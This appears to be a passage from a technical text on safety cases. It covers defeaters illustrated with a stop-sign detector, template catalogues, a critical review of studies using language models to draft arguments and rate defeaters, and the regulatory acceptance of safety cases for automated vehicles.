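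Suppose a team claims that the test data for its stop-sign detector represent operation. Its evidence is a report on 6,000 signs, which shows that weather, light and type of road occur in the same proportions in the test data as in recordings from cars in the same region. The team infers that if these three features match, the data are representative. A reviewer raises three defeaters:

| Type | Defeater | Investigation |
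|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The car will drive all year, but the team recorded the test images between May and September | Check the recording dates |
| Undermining | The weather labels come from weather stations up to 40 kilometres away | Compare a sample of labels with the images |
| Undercutting | Faded signs may be too rare in the test data even if weather, light and road type match | Compare their share with the road authority's inspection records |

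The dates confirm the first defeater. The team has to record winter images or restrict the ODD to the summer months, because better wording can't fix this. For the second defeater, the team checks the labels on 300 images and finds 10 errors, which are not concentrated in any kind of weather. It considers the defeater refuted and files the figures with its reasons.

The third is the most serious. According to the inspection records, 2% of signs on the road are faded, compared with 0.5% in the test data. If the detector misses 20% of faded signs and 0.1% of the others, it will miss about 0.5% of signs on the road but only 0.2% of those in the test data. The team could correct for this by giving faded signs more weight, but it has only 30 of them, so it needs to collect more.

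The reviewer may then challenge the repair. For example, if the road authority inspects only main roads, the 2% may be too low for country lanes. The claim then counts as unsupported again until the team answers the objection.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same strict rule to safety cases for advanced AI and treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But under this rule, a safety case that nobody has challenged looks finished because it has no open defeaters, and a manager with a deadline has a reason to discourage new ones. A team can also raise weak defeaters because they are easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a record for each defeater, with its rationale, assumptions and potential impact. The rationale matters most when the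 team dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers check the reasoning.

Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave how to do it to separate work. They cite reports that a related method, which works entirely by eliminating doubts, has been used successfully on real systems. But their own procedure can only process doubts that somebody raises, so an assessor should find out who looked for defeaters, how long they spent and whether they had any stake in the result.

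### A larger catalogue of templates

Defeaters can improve a safety case built from any pattern. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues argued that the patterns themselves also need replacing, at least for modern AI. They object that organisations use the same terms differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may not mean the same as another's. They also argue that earlier classifications each cover only part of a safety case, such as the types of evidence. They say existing patterns, including those of Wozniak and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues, do not cover abilities that emerge after training, tasks without an agreed right answer, or models that keep changing.

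Their alternative is a catalogue from which an author selects and combines elements:

| Element | Types |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Argument | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, field data, model-based |

Four patterns combine these for recurring situations: testing that uncovers new abilities, comparison with an existing system when there is no ground truth, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The case study covers a government system for evaluating tenders, so it provides no evidence about vehicles.

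The comparison pattern may still be useful for cars, for instance to argue that a detector misses no more stop signs than a human driver. Lee and colleagues point out that many of the people or systems used as the baseline have never had formal certification. Such an argument can show that the risk has not grown, but not that the original risk was acceptable.

A catalogue like this makes it harder to forget a whole type of evidence. It helps less with spotting a missing hazard, because an argument that covers nine hazards out of ten still fits the label "risk-based argument". Lee and colleagues also envisage a software "validator" that government bodies would use to check that submitted safety cases are complete and consistent. If the validator checks completeness against a template, it will accept the argument that omits the tenth hazard.

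### Language models as authors and reviewers

Filling in a pattern and looking for defeaters are both slow, so researchers have tried using language models for both. Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed this research for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and found 14 works. Seven proposed using language models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate arguments into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight described a test of whether the method worked.

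Four studies tested a model's knowledge of safety case notation, which shows little because the answers are in online manuals. Six compared a model's output with human-written material. In one of these, researchers used a model to find defeaters for 58 statements from a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, and its output fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman object that the published examples may have been in the models' training data, and that most were small and academic. They conclude that none of the studies showed that the method works.

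A later study by Odu and others tested how well language models fill in patterns. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports that the study found the results "relatively good" but not sufficient for certifying critical systems without human involvement. Patterns make it likely that generated text will hide missing analysis. In SCSC's aircraft-brake template, for example, "TBD" marks each missing analysis, and a language model could replace every "TBD" with a plausible sentence in seconds. If nobody checks those sentences against the brake software, the safety case is worse than before, because the gaps are no longer visible.

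For defeaters, it is hard even to establish which ones are good. Rohlinger and colleagues used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two safety cases, 75 for an adaptive cruise control and 97 for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had independently rated three parts of each defeater as missing, generic or specific. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

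κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases (56%) on why the flaws in the cruise control argument mattered. Chance alone would have produced 57% agreement. One defeater, or objection to the argument, is that the car relies on a machine-learning system whose inner workings nobody has analysed. That is true of nearly every neural network, which may explain why people can't agree on whether such an objection is useful.

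Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating, mainly on defeaters where the reviewers agreed. They tested it on defeaters where the reviewers disagreed about the flaw or the reason. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) and conclude that the program reduces subjectivity. The score is less impressive than it looks because it appears to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer, which is easy when the reviewers disagree. Their figures imply that, when rating the reasons in the cruise control argument, a program that always answered "specific" would have matched at least one reviewer in 40 of 42 cases. The trained program gave that answer in 40 of the 42 cases, and its agreement with each reviewer was close to chance (−0.09 and 0.10).

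Much stronger language models have appeared since GPT-4, so these studies probably underestimate what current ones can do. Repeating the studies with newer models would not fix their design, because similarity to an earlier human answer does not show that a defeater is correct or important. A better experiment would plant known faults in realistic safety cases and measure how many a reviewer finds with and without the model. It should test the person and the model together because, as Graydon and Lehman stress, supervising a machine's output differs from doing the analysis, and nobody knows how well people supervise it. They also suggest a cheaper alternative to include in the comparison, a human reviewer with a good checklist of defeaters.

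### Who has to accept a safety case

Whether a company needs a safety case depends on the industry and the country. In Britain, according to Habli and colleagues, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before they can be approved. Hobbs notes that the standard EN 50129 requires one for railways and ISO 26262 requires one for cars. However, a company has to follow a standard only if a law, a contract or its own policy requires it to.

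The same is true of UL 4600, which makes the safety case its central requirement for autonomous products. Its long lists of things a team may have overlooked help make the case more complete. It sets no pass mark for safety, so the assessor must judge whether the argument is good enough.

Governments give their authorities different roles in checking automated cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so they do not need a federal agency to accept a safety case before selling a car. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires approval authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety concept and audit its safety management. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires manufacturers to give the authority access to their safety documentation. Much of what these authorities examine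 would belong in a safety case, even if the manufacturer does not use that term.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This gives the top claim of a British safety case a legal benchmark. The manufacturer still has to turn that benchmark into a testable measure, such as the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept that measure.
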